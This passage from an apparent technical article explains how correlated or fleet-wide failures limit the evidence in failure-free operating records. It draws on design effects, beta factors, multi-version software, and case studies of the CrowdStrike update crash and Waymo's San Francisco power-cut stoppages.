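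Waymo gives three reasons for pooling miles driven by different versions and configurations. Splitting the miles would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions, recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and researchers routinely group even different manufacturers' systems when they study a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo intends the pooled record to measure its effect on road safety so far, and it reviews each new configuration separately before release to establish whether that configuration is safe.

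The pooled figure is good evidence about the past average, but it would hardly change if the newest release were dangerous. Suppose that release had driven 5 million of the 271 million miles and had ten times the average rate of injury crashes, or nearly twice the human rate. The overall reduction would then be 79% instead of 82%.

Waymo's concern about small groups is also less serious now. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it covers 5 million miles in three weeks at most. Over that distance, a release with the average rate would have about three injury crashes, compared with 19 for human drivers. That is enough to show that the release is better than human drivers, but not whether it is worse than the previous release. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would detect the change over 5 million miles only about one time in three.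 A release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate of such crashes is below the human rate.

Outsiders cannot do these calculations for individual releases, because Waymo's downloadable mileage files are organised by location. Outsiders could compare successive editions of the data to get a rate for each period, which would at least show whether the recent average is getting worse.

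Waymo does not assume that its record applies to new hardware. In July 2026, it announced that the sixth generation of its driving system had begun to drive a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board while the company validates the combination. Those miles do not count towards the driverless total.

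## How much evidence a record holds when units are not independent

Even identical copies add nothing to each other's evidence if every trigger reaches them all at the same time. Suppose a million copies start together and run for 100 hours without a failure, for a total of 100 million unit-hours. If each trigger reaches only one copy, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per 100 million hours, which is low enough for SIL 3. The bound rises to 3 per 100 hours if each trigger reaches all the copies.

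The *effective exposure* of a record is the amount of independent operating time that would provide as much evidence as the record does. It depends on how many copies a trigger reaches. The table assumes that the million copies run at 1,000 sites, with 1,000 at each.

| Reach of a trigger | Effective exposure | 95% bound on the failures it causes, per copy |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 100 million hours | 3 per 100 million hours |
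| All copies at one site | 100,000 hours | 3 per 100,000 hours |
| The whole fleet | 100 hours | 3 per 100 hours |

A failure-free record does not show which of these triggers exist. A copy's whole failure rate could come from triggers that reach the entire fleet, so without further information the bound is 0.03 per hour. To claim one of the lower figures, an assessor has to show that triggers with a wider reach are absent or very rare. Most of the evidence for that comes from the design, especially from which clocks, networks and data feeds the copies share.

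### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview people in groups. Twenty people from one street tend to have similar incomes, so they are less informative about a country than twenty people from different towns. Suppose a sample consists of groups of m people, and the answers of any two people in the same group have correlation c, which is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the estimated average is then larger than for an independent sample by a factor called the *design effect*:

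1 + (m - 1)c

The formula comes from adding up variances. If one answer has variance v, the total of m independent answers has variance mv. If each pair of answers has correlation c, each of the m(m - 1) ordered pairs in the group adds cv, so the variance of the total becomes mv × (1 + (m - 1)c).

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally precise. For one million sessions of a program in groups of 1,000, with c = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. The million sessions are therefore equivalent to about 91,000 independent sessions.

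| Correlation c | A million sessions in groups of 1,000 count as | A million sessions in one group count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91,000 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

If the sessions in a group have correlation c with each other, the group can never count as more than 1/c independent sessions, however large it is. If the whole fleet forms one group with a correlation of 0.01, a million sessions count as about 100 independent ones, and so would a billion. Adding sessions to existing groups soon makes little difference, so further evidence has to come from new groups, which always help.

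When failures are rare, the design effect is roughly the number of sessions that fail together. Suppose each trigger makes exactly j sessions in a group fail. If one session has failed, the chance that a particular other session in its group has also failed is (j - 1)/(m - 1), which for rare failures is very nearly the correlation. Substituting it for c gives a design effect of j. A correlation of 0.01 in groups of 1,000 corresponds to about 11 sessions failing at a time. The record then had about one-eleventh as many chances to include a trigger as it would if each failure had its own.

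A very different pattern can produce the same correlation. If 99% of failures affect a single session and 1% belong to events that stop a whole group, c is again about 0.01. Because almost every failure is then a separate event, a million failure-free sessions count as about 990,000 independent ones when estimating the average rate. If failures are rare, dividing by the design effect gives the lowest count compatible with a given correlation, so it is a cautious choice when nobody knows the pattern.

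The assessor still needs a value for c but cannot estimate it from a failure-free record, because correlation cannot be measured when every outcome is the same. The value has to come from older failures, minor errors that the copies log, or judgement.

### Dependence in a fleet of disk drives

An owner whose fleet has had enough failures can measure dependence directly. Schroeder and Gibson (2007), in *Disk failures in the real world*, studied several large computer installations. One was a cluster of 765 computers with about 3,400 disk drives, whose log gives exact times for about 600 disk events over five years, or about ten a month.

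If drives failed independently at a constant rate, fewer than one month in 400 would have 20 or more replacements, but nearly a fifth of all months did. About one month in 3,000 would have one replacement or none, but another fifth did. These two shares alone imply that the variance of the monthly count was at least 3.5 times what independent failures would produce. By the survey rule, the 600 events hold no more evidence about the average rate than roughly 170 independent ones would.

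Some of this variation comes from ageing rather than shared triggers. The replacement rate rose as the drives aged, and a rising rate also makes months with many replacements cluster together. Over the whole five years, the correlation between one week's replacements and the previous week's was 0.72. Weeks that followed a week with many replacements had nine times as many as weeks that followed a week with few. In the third year alone, when the drives had less time to age, the ratio was only about two. When Schroeder and Gibson used only the second and third years, a chi-square test no longer rejected the Poisson distribution for the monthly counts.

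Ageing does not fully explain the correlations, which were still between 0.4 and 0.8 within single years. Even in six-month periods, the times between replacements did not follow the exponential distribution expected if failures were independent and the rate constant. Over the whole log, two drives failed within the same hour four times as often as that distribution predicts. Schroeder and Gibson mention temperature as one possible shared cause, since every disk in an overheated machine room is more likely to fail, but they did not measure its contribution.

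These drives could fail independently because their mechanical parts wore out separately. Copies of a program have no parts that wear out, so their failures are independent only to the extent that the copies receive different inputs or receive them at different times.

### Tests that resemble the previous test

The design effect treats all members of a group alike. Successive demands on one system are different, because a demand usually has more in common with the one just before it than with one from last month. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, give several reasons why one failure makes another more likely:

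- The failure may corrupt stored data that the next run uses.
- It may be a sign that the computer is overloaded.
- In control software the inputs change gradually, so a program that has just met an input it handles wrongly will probably get similar ones next.

They warn that positive correlation between test runs makes estimates of the probability of failure too optimistic.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, represent such dependence with a 1973 model by Klotz. Its two parameters are x, the probability of failure on demand, and k (written λ in the paper), the chance that a failure is followed by another. Outcomes are independent if k equals x, but if k is larger, both failures and successes cluster.

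The chance q that a failure follows a success is then fixed, because the share of failures stays the same from one demand to the next. Failures that follow a failure make up xk of all demands, and failures that follow a success make up (1 - x)q. Together they must equal x, which gives q = (1 - k)x/(1 - x). In a run of n successes, the first demand succeeds with probability 1 - x, and each of the others follows a success and so succeeds with probability 1 - q. The chance of a failure-free record is therefore

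(1 - x) × (1 - (1 - k)x/(1 - x))^(n - 1)

For small x, this is close to exp(-x × (1 + (1 - k)(n - 1))). If the tests were independent, it would be about exp(-xn). The n correlated tests therefore count as 1 + (1 - k)(n - 1) independent ones, which is about (1 - k)n in a long record unless k is extremely close to 1.

The factor 1 - k arises for the same reason as the design effect. Failures come in bursts that last 1/(1 - k) demands on average, so a fraction 1 - k of the failures start a new burst. The table applies this factor to 46,000 failure-free demands, roughly the size of the test at Sizewell B.

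| k | Average length of a burst | Tests that count | 99% bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 46,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 23,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 460 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | endless | 1 | 99 in 100 |

For a reliable system, the correlation between one outcome and the next is almost equal to k. A value of 0.01 reduces the effective number of tests here by only 1%, whereas a correlation of 0.01 in groups of 1,000 sessions reduced the effective number of sessions by 91%. The effects differ because correlation in the Klotz model drops from 0.01 between consecutive demands to 0.0001 between demands two apart, while in the survey formula every session has the same correlation with 999 others. An assessor therefore needs to know how many other outcomes each one is correlated with, as well as how strongly.

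At k = 1, a system either passes every test or fails every test, so ten billion passed tests provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao point out that, in this case, a system with a 1 in 10,000 probability of failing on a demand has a 0.9999 probability of passing any number of tests.

Few real systems behave like this, but some test set-ups do. Unreliable software could pass every test if the tests are all of a kind it handles well, or if the program that checks the answers misses the errors. A fleet has the same weakness if all its copies report failures through one faulty logging service.

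### When more clean tests lower confidence

Nobody knows k exactly, so Salako and Zhao let the assessor express doubt about independence as a probability. They then use conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs. In their example, the system should fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and three assessors start 60%, 63% and 83% confident that it meets this requirement. Each assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation between successive tests and another 5% to negative correlation, in which a failure makes failure on the next test less likely.

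If these assessors assumed independence, their confidence would approach certainty as failure-free tests accumulated. Because they doubt it, their confidence rises almost as fast at first, but then peaks and falls towards zero.

A simplified calculation with three possible systems shows how this happens. Before testing, the assessor considers it

- 75% likely that the system fails once in 100,000 demands, with independent tests
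- 20% likely that it fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands, with independent tests
- 5% likely that it fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands, with k = 1.

The next table shows the assessor's confidence that the target is met. In the column without doubt, the tests are independent in all three cases. In the last column, the good system has no faults instead of failing once in 100,000 demands.

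| Failure-free tests | No doubt about independence | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, good system has no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.99% | 43% | 94% |
| 1 million | over 99.99% | 0.1% | 94% |

Confidence rises up to about 36,000 tests, mainly because a clean record makes the bad system with independent tests implausible. After that, confidence falls because the record starts to count against the good system too. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about one chance in 22,000 of passing a million independent tests. The bad system with k = 1 still passes a million tests with a probability of 0.9999, so it eventually becomes the only plausible explanation.

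The fall to zero does not literally describe what a sensible person would believe. The calculation assigns the whole 5% doubt to a bad system, although a good system's tests could just as well be correlated. The calculation also leaves out any system better than one failure in 100,000, which is what most people would suspect after a million clean tests. The peak matters more in practice. With a 5% doubt, this assessor's confidence never rises above about 90%, however many tests the system passes. Reducing the doubt to 1% raises the peak to about 97.5%, so beyond a certain point investigating the tests is better than running more of them. For example, the assessor could plant known errors to see whether the log records them.

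Believing that the software may have no faults also weakens the result. Salako and Zhao remarked on this from preliminary work and confirmed it in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A fault-free system passes any number of tests, so a long clean record is never evidence against the system being fault-free, and confidence rises to a ceiling instead of falling. In the simplified calculation the ceiling is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.05), or about 94%. The belief may be reasonable for a nuclear protection system that is simple enough to be free of faults. The paper does not allow it for driverless cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning.

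Doubt about negative correlation made no visible difference to the three assessors' results. When failures are rare, two hardly ever occur in succession even if they are independent, so a system in which they never do is almost indistinguishable from one with independent failures.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* also notes that a few failures can help. A system with k = 1 either passes every test or fails every test, so one failure among many successes rules out k = 1. Excluding values slightly below 1 takes many more tests.

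Both papers model a series of demands on one system. To extend their results to copies that run side by side, an analyst must first put the outcomes in some order, as the second paper does when it treats the miles driven by a fleet of cars as one sequence. If the analyst lists outcomes by time, a trigger that stops 1,000 copies at once appears as 1,000 failures in a row. This corresponds to k = 0.999, and one outcome in 1,000 counts. But the model has a single value of k for the whole record, so it cannot represent triggers that return at particular times. Salako and Zhao give the example of bad weather that is more likely on a flight path at certain times of year.

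### Minimum periods and spread start dates

Requiring a minimum period as well as a minimum number of operating hours limits how much evidence can be claimed from a large fleet over a short time. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours and two years. A million copies would log the hours in a single hour, but the two-year minimum would still apply. The 2003 edition, as Schäbe and Braband quote it, also calls for experience "with different equipments". Variety helps because a trigger that depends on one type of hardware or one neighbouring system will not reach every copy. Schäbe and Braband note that the standard does not explain its figures, so it is unclear whether they were chosen with shared triggers in mind.

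Two years is still a short record for triggers that reach the whole fleet. Its 17,520 hours support an upper bound of 1.7 such events per 10,000 hours, about 17 times the ceiling for SIL 1. Lowering that bound to the ceiling would take 34 years without such an event, no matter how many copies were running. A supplier who wants to claim more has to argue from the design that no such trigger exists, or that it can reach only some of the copies.

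The amount of evidence also depends on when the sessions run. If a million one-hour sessions all run in the same hour, they cover one hour of the conditions the fleet shares. Spread evenly over a year, the same sessions cover 8,760 hours of those conditions, with about 114 sessions running at any moment. The number of unit-hours is the same, but the bound on the rate of fleet-wide triggers falls from 3 per hour to 3.4 per 10,000 hours.

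For copies that run continuously, staggered starts also help an analyst distinguish faults that depend on running time from faults that depend on the calendar date. The two kinds of fault produce different patterns of failures when starts are staggered, but they can't be told apart when every copy starts on the same day, because all the copies then reach 100 days of running time on the same date.

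Separation in time can also justify treating runs as independent. Strigini and Littlewood use a telephone switch as an example. An event in one area can bring a wave of calls to it, and each call changes the data stored in the switch, so successive calls are not independent tests. But most of these effects are short-lived, so two calls far apart in time are practically independent. They add that such simplifications are assumptions about how the switch behaves, which testers should check by experiment or by inspecting the design.

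### Counting events by cause

For software whose failures come in bursts, Strigini and Littlewood recommend counting each burst as one event. If bursts are far apart, their starting times follow a Poisson process closely enough for the usual formulas to apply. The same method works across a fleet if the analyst groups failures by trigger. Ten copies failing on the same bad message count as one event, but ten copies failing on different days, each on its own bad input, count as ten, even if the fault in the code is the same.

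Counting events instead of failures can make a record look better than it is, unless the analyst also allows for the size of each event. Suppose one trigger stops ten copies in a fleet with 3 million hours of operation. If the ten failures are treated as independent, the 95% upper bound is 5.7 failures per million hours. Counting them as one event gives a bound of 1.6 events per million hours, which is far too low as a failure rate because it leaves out nine of the ten failures. If every event stops ten copies, the correct bound is ten times that, or 16 failures per million hours. This is nearly three times the bound for independent failures because one event is a much smaller sample than ten.

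Which failure rate to report depends on the harm that failures cause. Strigini and Littlewood describe a spacecraft program that fails in bursts of several consecutive cycles. If each failed cycle loses one photograph, the operator needs the average number of failures, counting every failure in a burst. If the first failure ends the mission, the operator needs the rate at which bursts begin.

Grouping failures by cause also requires a log that includes shared failures. At another of the installations that Schroeder and Gibson studied, the owner had 11,000 drives replaced in October 2006 after frequent errors in writing data. The owner and the supplier eventually traced the errors to a lubricant that was breaking down. The log contains 253 disk events for these drives, but the data do not count the 11,000 replacements as failures.

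## Faults in every copy and simultaneous failure

An assessor can know a fleet's average failure rate exactly without knowing how many copies will fail at the same time. Suppose a million copies of a program run continuously, and each fails once per million hours on average. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails every hour. If every trigger reaches all the copies simultaneously, the whole fleet fails together about once every 114 years. The long-run average is 8,760 copy failures a year in both cases and in all those in between.

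| Copies that each trigger stops | Average time between events | Copy failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 8,760 |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 8,760 |
| 100,000 | 11 years | 8,760 |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 8,760 |

The harm is very different. One failed copy an hour is routine work for a repair crew, and another copy can usually take over during the repair. If all the copies stop at once, none is left to take over. The fleet in the bottom row would also look the most reliable, because it has a 92% chance of going any ten years without a failure.

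An owner who relies on backups therefore needs to know both the average failure rate and the chance that a unit and its backup fail together.

### The beta factor

Engineers who design industrial safety equipment usually express this with the *beta factor*, β, the share of a unit's failures whose cause also disables the other units in its group. A unit with failure rate r has independent failures at rate (1 - β)r and common-cause failures at rate βr. In the standard model, a common cause always disables the whole group.

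Suppose each of two shutdown valves fails to close on 1% of demands, and either valve alone can stop the flow. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If 5% of each valve's failures come from causes that disable both (β = 5%), both fail on about 6 demands in 10,000, 5 of them from common causes. With β at 15%, the total is about 16 in 10,000, so adding the second valve makes failure to stop the flow only about six times less likely, instead of 100 times. A third valve of the same type would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining failures come from causes that disable every valve.

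For a long time, the oil and gas industry took its values of β from expert judgement and nuclear data. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, measured them at six Norwegian installations. They met with each installation's staff to review some 12,000 maintenance notifications from three to four years of operation, looking for dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had missed, such as a valve that did not close in its yearly test. They counted a group of such failures as a common-cause event if the units were of the same kind, failed from the same root cause, and were found in the same test or at about the same time in operation.

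| Equipment | Units | Dangerous failures | Share in common-cause events | Suggested β | β in the 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 228 | 73 | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 458 | 44 | 52% | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 2,356 | 148 | 22% | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 29% | 15% | 7% |
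| Process transmitters | 1,746 | 112 | 29% | 15% | 6% |

Of the 795 failures, 211 belonged to 55 events. The suggested values of β are two to four times those in the handbook Norwegian designers had been using, so earlier calculations for systems with backups were probably too optimistic. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), a later edition, lists updated values of β among its main changes.

Many of the events came from mistakes that had been present in every unit since installation. Nineteen shutdown valves closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were badly designed. Eleven others were a type that opens when it loses power, installed where the valve needed to close. Hauge and colleagues distinguish a *root cause*, which makes a unit fail, from a *coupling factor*, which spreads the failure to other units. Sand in a pipe is a root cause, and having two similar valves in the same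 pipe is a coupling factor.

### Why measured values of beta differ

The same record can give very different values of β. Hauge and colleagues show this with 346 level transmitters, which had 54 dangerous failures. Of these, 41 occurred singly and 13 belonged to three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters.

- Dividing the 13 failures by all 54 gives 24%.
- Counting each event as a double failure, whatever its size, gives 6 out of 47, or 13%.
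- Estimating the chance that one particular transmitter fails when another in its group has failed gives 18%, if every group contains nine transmitters.

The maintenance records did not show how large the groups were, so Hauge and colleagues set the group size equal to the size of the largest event. With groups of 20 transmitters, the last method would have given about 7%. A quoted β is incomplete without the method and the group size, because it depends heavily on both.

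The number of simultaneous failures also depends on how an event is defined. IEC 61508 includes only failures of separate channels in one system that cause the system to fail. Hauge and colleagues also counted valves in different systems, such as two blowdown valves on neighbouring sections of a plant, because a fire may require both. However, their time limit reduces the count. If a design fault disables one valve this year and an identical valve next year, they count two independent failures.

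It is sometimes unclear whether an event counts as a common-cause failure. During a fire at one installation, several emergency valves closed too slowly. They all got their hydraulic power from one unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. An analyst could record this as a common-cause failure of the valves or as a single failure of the hydraulic unit. Hauge and colleagues prefer to model the hydraulic unit separately. This gives the valves a lower β, although just as many of them fail together.

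β also differs between sites, like the failure rates themselves. For shutdown valves it ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another, and at one site every dangerous failure of a fire damper belonged to a common-cause event. The suggested value for fire dampers is partly a judgement, since the three methods gave 52%, 36% and 37% and Hauge and colleagues chose 20%.

Nuclear operators have pooled this kind of data across countries since 1994, in the International Common Cause Data Exchange. Pandey writes in *Statistical Analysis of Common Cause Failure Data*, a report for the Canadian regulator, that analysts relied on expert judgement in the early years because they lacked data. Pandey reviews several alternatives to the beta factor and prefers a model with a separate rate for each number of units that fail together. That model doesn't assume that a common cause always disables the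 whole group, but the analyst has to estimate more rates from the same few events. Pandey uses empirical Bayes to combine data from different plants, as other analysts do for ordinary failure rates.

A designer without measurements can use a checklist of about 40 questions in IEC 61508, on matters such as physical separation and staff training. It gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that connect them. Hauge and colleagues think the 10% ceiling may be too low for some sites. Their figures don't cover logic units, because the installations' records didn't label these separately. The measured values are therefore of little use for software, where the common-cause share can be far higher.

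### When some demands are harder than others

In the 1980s, some designers of flight controls hoped to protect against software faults by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, three that each had a 1% chance of failure would fail together only once in a million demands. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that writing the versions separately is not enough to make their failures independent, because some demands are harder than others.

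Let q be the chance that a version fails on a particular demand, if someone picks the version at random from all those that programmers might write. Since the teams work separately, the chance that k versions all fail on that demand is q^k. Demands arrive at random, so the overall chance is an average over them:

chance that k versions all fail = mean of q^k

For two versions, the mean of q² equals the square of the mean of q plus the variance of q. The versions therefore fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning every demand is equally hard. The table gives three cases in which a single version fails on 1% of demands.

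| How q varies between demands | Two versions both fail | Three versions all fail | Chance that a second version fails if the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every demand | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| 10% on a tenth of demands, otherwise 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 100% on a hundredth of demands, otherwise 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100% |

Nobody can tell these cases apart by testing one version, because it fails once in 100 demands in all three.

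Identical copies of a deterministic program all fail together if they start from the same state and face the same demand that triggers a fault, so a thousand copies are no safer than one. The valves and detectors at the Norwegian installations were closer to the middle case, where failures are partly dependent, because units of one design still differ in wear and dirt. Copies of a program with a random element, such as an AI model that samples its output, can fall anywhere between fully independent and fully simultaneous failure.

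Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of q, so they calculated what plausible values would imply. In one example, almost 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. A vote among five versions then fails about 100 times less often than a single version, whereas assuming that versions fail independently would predict a more than 100,000-fold improvement. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions instead of five.

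Adding versions can even make a majority vote less reliable. If 60% of all possible versions fail on some input, a larger vote is more likely to produce a wrong majority on that input, just as a larger poll is more likely to reflect the real majority.

The formula gives an average over all the versions programmers might write, so a particular pair can do better. Two versions that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together, however often each fails alone, but someone has to show that their failures don't overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

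### Triggers that can reach a whole fleet

Identical copies usually face different demands, but five kinds of trigger can reach many of them at once.

| Trigger | Why it reaches many copies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date or running time | The copies share a calendar or started together | Disk drives of the same age that fail at 32,768 hours |
| Update | The maker sends all copies the same change | Security software in July 2024 |
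| Shared service | The copies depend on one supply, server or data feed | Emergency valves on one hydraulic unit |
| Loss of power or network | An outage affects a whole area | Driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025 |
| Hostile input | An attacker can reuse an input that works | A GPS jammer near a site with many copies |

Makers have the most control over failures triggered by dates and updates. A tester can set a clock forward to next February or to the 249th day of running, and the maker decides when an update goes out and to whom. Operators can also rehearse a power cut, though they can't choose when a real one happens.

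Hostile input is the most serious problem for a claim based on operating hours, because an attacker can change how often an input arrives. An attacker can send every copy, on the same day, an input that would occur by accident once in a billion hours, so hours without an attack are evidence only about accidental failures.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, a US security company, makes Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs inside the core of Windows, so an error there can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one data file crashed customers' computers around the world.

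Falcon receives new code in occasional releases. It also receives detection rules as data files, which the installed code interprets, so the company can respond to a new kind of attack without changing the code. Version 7.11, from February 2024, added a rule type for attacks that abuse communication between programs. The rule type's definition listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. Any rule that needed the 21st value would make the program read past the end of the list of values.

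The tests didn't need that value because every rule in the 12 automated test cases the developers had chosen had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the program never looked for anything there. The early rules that customers received also had wildcards there. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that the rule type passed a stress test on 5 March, after which CrowdStrike released the first rule. Three more followed between 8 and 24 April, and all of them worked as expected.

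At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A checking program approved them because it was designed on the assumption that the code would supply 21 values. The next time Windows reported communication between programs, Falcon tried to read the missing 21st value and the machine crashed. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike reveals what went wrong* reports that about 8.5 million machines were affected and that those online between 04:09 and 05:27 were exposed.

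The operating record before that morning would have looked excellent. CrowdStrike does not state how many hours version 7.11 had run, but if these 8.5 million machines had each used it for just one hour a day since 5 March, they would have accumulated about 1.2 billion hours without this failure. That is nearly four times what a SIL 4 claim requires at 95% confidence, but none of those hours would have tested the 21st field.

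Counting releases instead of hours gives a much more cautious estimate. After four successful releases of a rule type, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one fails is 53%. Even this bound assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones, and this release differed from them in the one respect that mattered.

The company's report lists six shortcomings. Nobody had checked the number of fields when compiling the code, the program did not check the length of its list before reading from it, the tests were too uniform, the checking program contained a logic error, and the developers had not tried each new rule in the actual interpreter. Fixing almost any one of these five would have prevented the crashes. The sixth was that the company did not release the rules in stages. Doing so would have limited the number of machines that crashed.

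### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some vehicles waited in the street for an answer.

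Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, according to a submission to the state regulator cited by The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* says the count covers stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one vehicle may account for several stoppages. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. Waymo suspended the service and, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), resumed it a day later.

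A shared service can turn a minor need for help into a standstill. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each make one request per hour of driving, and each request takes a staff member one minute. About 17 people are then busy at any time, so a staff of 30 is easily enough. If an outage raises the rate to ten requests per hour, each vehicle needs an answer every six minutes of driving, but 30 people can answer only 30 requests a minute. The average wait settles at about 27 minutes, which leaves most of the fleet standing still.

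The dark signals were the common trigger, but the vehicles also delayed each other through the queue. The beta-factor model doesn't cover such effects, and Hauge and colleagues deliberately excluded cascading failures from their counts. Earlier outages wouldn't have given much warning either. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it began operating, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

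The event is barely visible in an average over all the fleet's driving. Waymo cites more than 100 million driverless miles, so the 1,593 stoppages average at most 16 per million miles. They did serious harm because they happened together, in one city, when emergency crews needed the roads. The same number of short stops spread over several years and cities would have been a nuisance. A count of injury crashes would omit most of the stoppages, because a vehicle can block an ambulance without crashing.

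### Staged release

In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small part of the fleet, watches the results, then sends it to larger parts. CrowdStrike adopted this for its detection rules after July 2024. A new rule now has to pass a trial with a small group before it moves through successive rings of customers, with a waiting period at each step. The company can withdraw the rule if problems appear, and customers can choose when and where they receive new rules.

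If the first group on 19 July had been 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. Staging works very well against a fault like this one, which the update itself soon triggers on any machine that receives it.

Staged rollout works less well against rare triggers. If a fault makes each copy fail independently at a rate of r failures per hour, a stage with m copies that lasts t hours reveals it with probability 1 - exp(-rmt). A stage of 10,000 copies that lasts one day provides 240,000 hours of operation. It will almost certainly reveal a fault that causes one failure per 10,000 hours, but it has only a 21% chance of revealing one that causes one failure per million hours. It cannot reveal a fault that occurs only on 29 February unless the stage includes that day.

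A small rollout stage can also miss problems that depend on fleet size. If Waymo had tested its confirmation requests on ten vehicles during a power cut, the staff would probably have answered every one promptly.

Delaying an update to security software also carries a risk, because the last customers to receive a new detection rule remain exposed to the attack it detects. A maker has to weigh that risk against the risk of releasing a faulty rule. It can shorten the stages for an urgent rule, but sending even an urgent rule to every machine in the same minute loses most of the benefit of a staged release.

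### Different versions and different start times

An owner can limit joint failure by running different products side by side. Suppose half of the million copies come from another supplier, and each supplier's half stops completely once every 114 years from its own trigger. A stoppage then happens about every 57 years, twice as often as before, but it leaves half a million copies working. The average failure rate per copy is the same.

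This works only as far as the products fail on different demands. Two products may contain the same library or depend on the same time server, and Eckhardt and Lee's result suggests that even programs written by unrelated teams will tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Hauge and colleagues point out that variety can also introduce maintenance errors, because technicians who maintain many kinds of device work on each kind less often and become less familiar with it. They see more value in variety for measuring liquid levels, where a single measuring principle can perform poorly as the liquid's density changes, than for valves or pressure transmitters.

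Starting copies at different times protects against faults that depend on running time. If operators of the Boeing 787 had started its four main generator control units 60 days apart, no two would have reached the 248-day limit on the same day. But staggered starts don't protect against faults triggered by a calendar date. The staggering is also easily lost, because a power cut restarts every copy in the area at once and an update can restart the whole fleet overnight.

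The remaining option is to make copies depend less on shared services. A plant can give some of its emergency valves a second hydraulic unit. Waymo chose to send its vehicles information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but the whole fleet may come to depend on the new data feed.

### One fix for every copy

Identical copies also have a large advantage, because a single correction can remove a fault from all of them. People have to fix worn or badly designed hardware one unit at a time, and they often treat only the symptom. At one of the installations that Hauge and colleagues studied, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test, and the same six failed again two years later. Six days after the crashes, CrowdStrike changed its code to check the length of the list, then prepared the correction for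 every Windows version of the program from 7.11 onwards. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again.

The size of this advantage depends on whether the copies meet the trigger separately or all at once. Suppose a fault makes each of a million copies fail once per million hours on average, and the maker needs a week after the first failure to find and correct it. If the copies meet the trigger separately, about 168 fail during that week and none fail from this fault afterwards, compared with 8,760 failures a year without the correction. If the trigger reaches every copy at once, all million fail before the maker knows the fault exists.

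A maker can still correct a shared fault in time if someone finds it before anything triggers it. For all but one of the affected products, HPE's customers had about eight months to install new firmware before any drive could reach the 40,000-hour limit.

The correction is also an update, so it can carry a new fault to every copy by the same route. It may also fail to reach copies that have already stopped. When a fleet is down, the urgency puts pressure on the maker to skip the stages that would catch a mistake in the correction.

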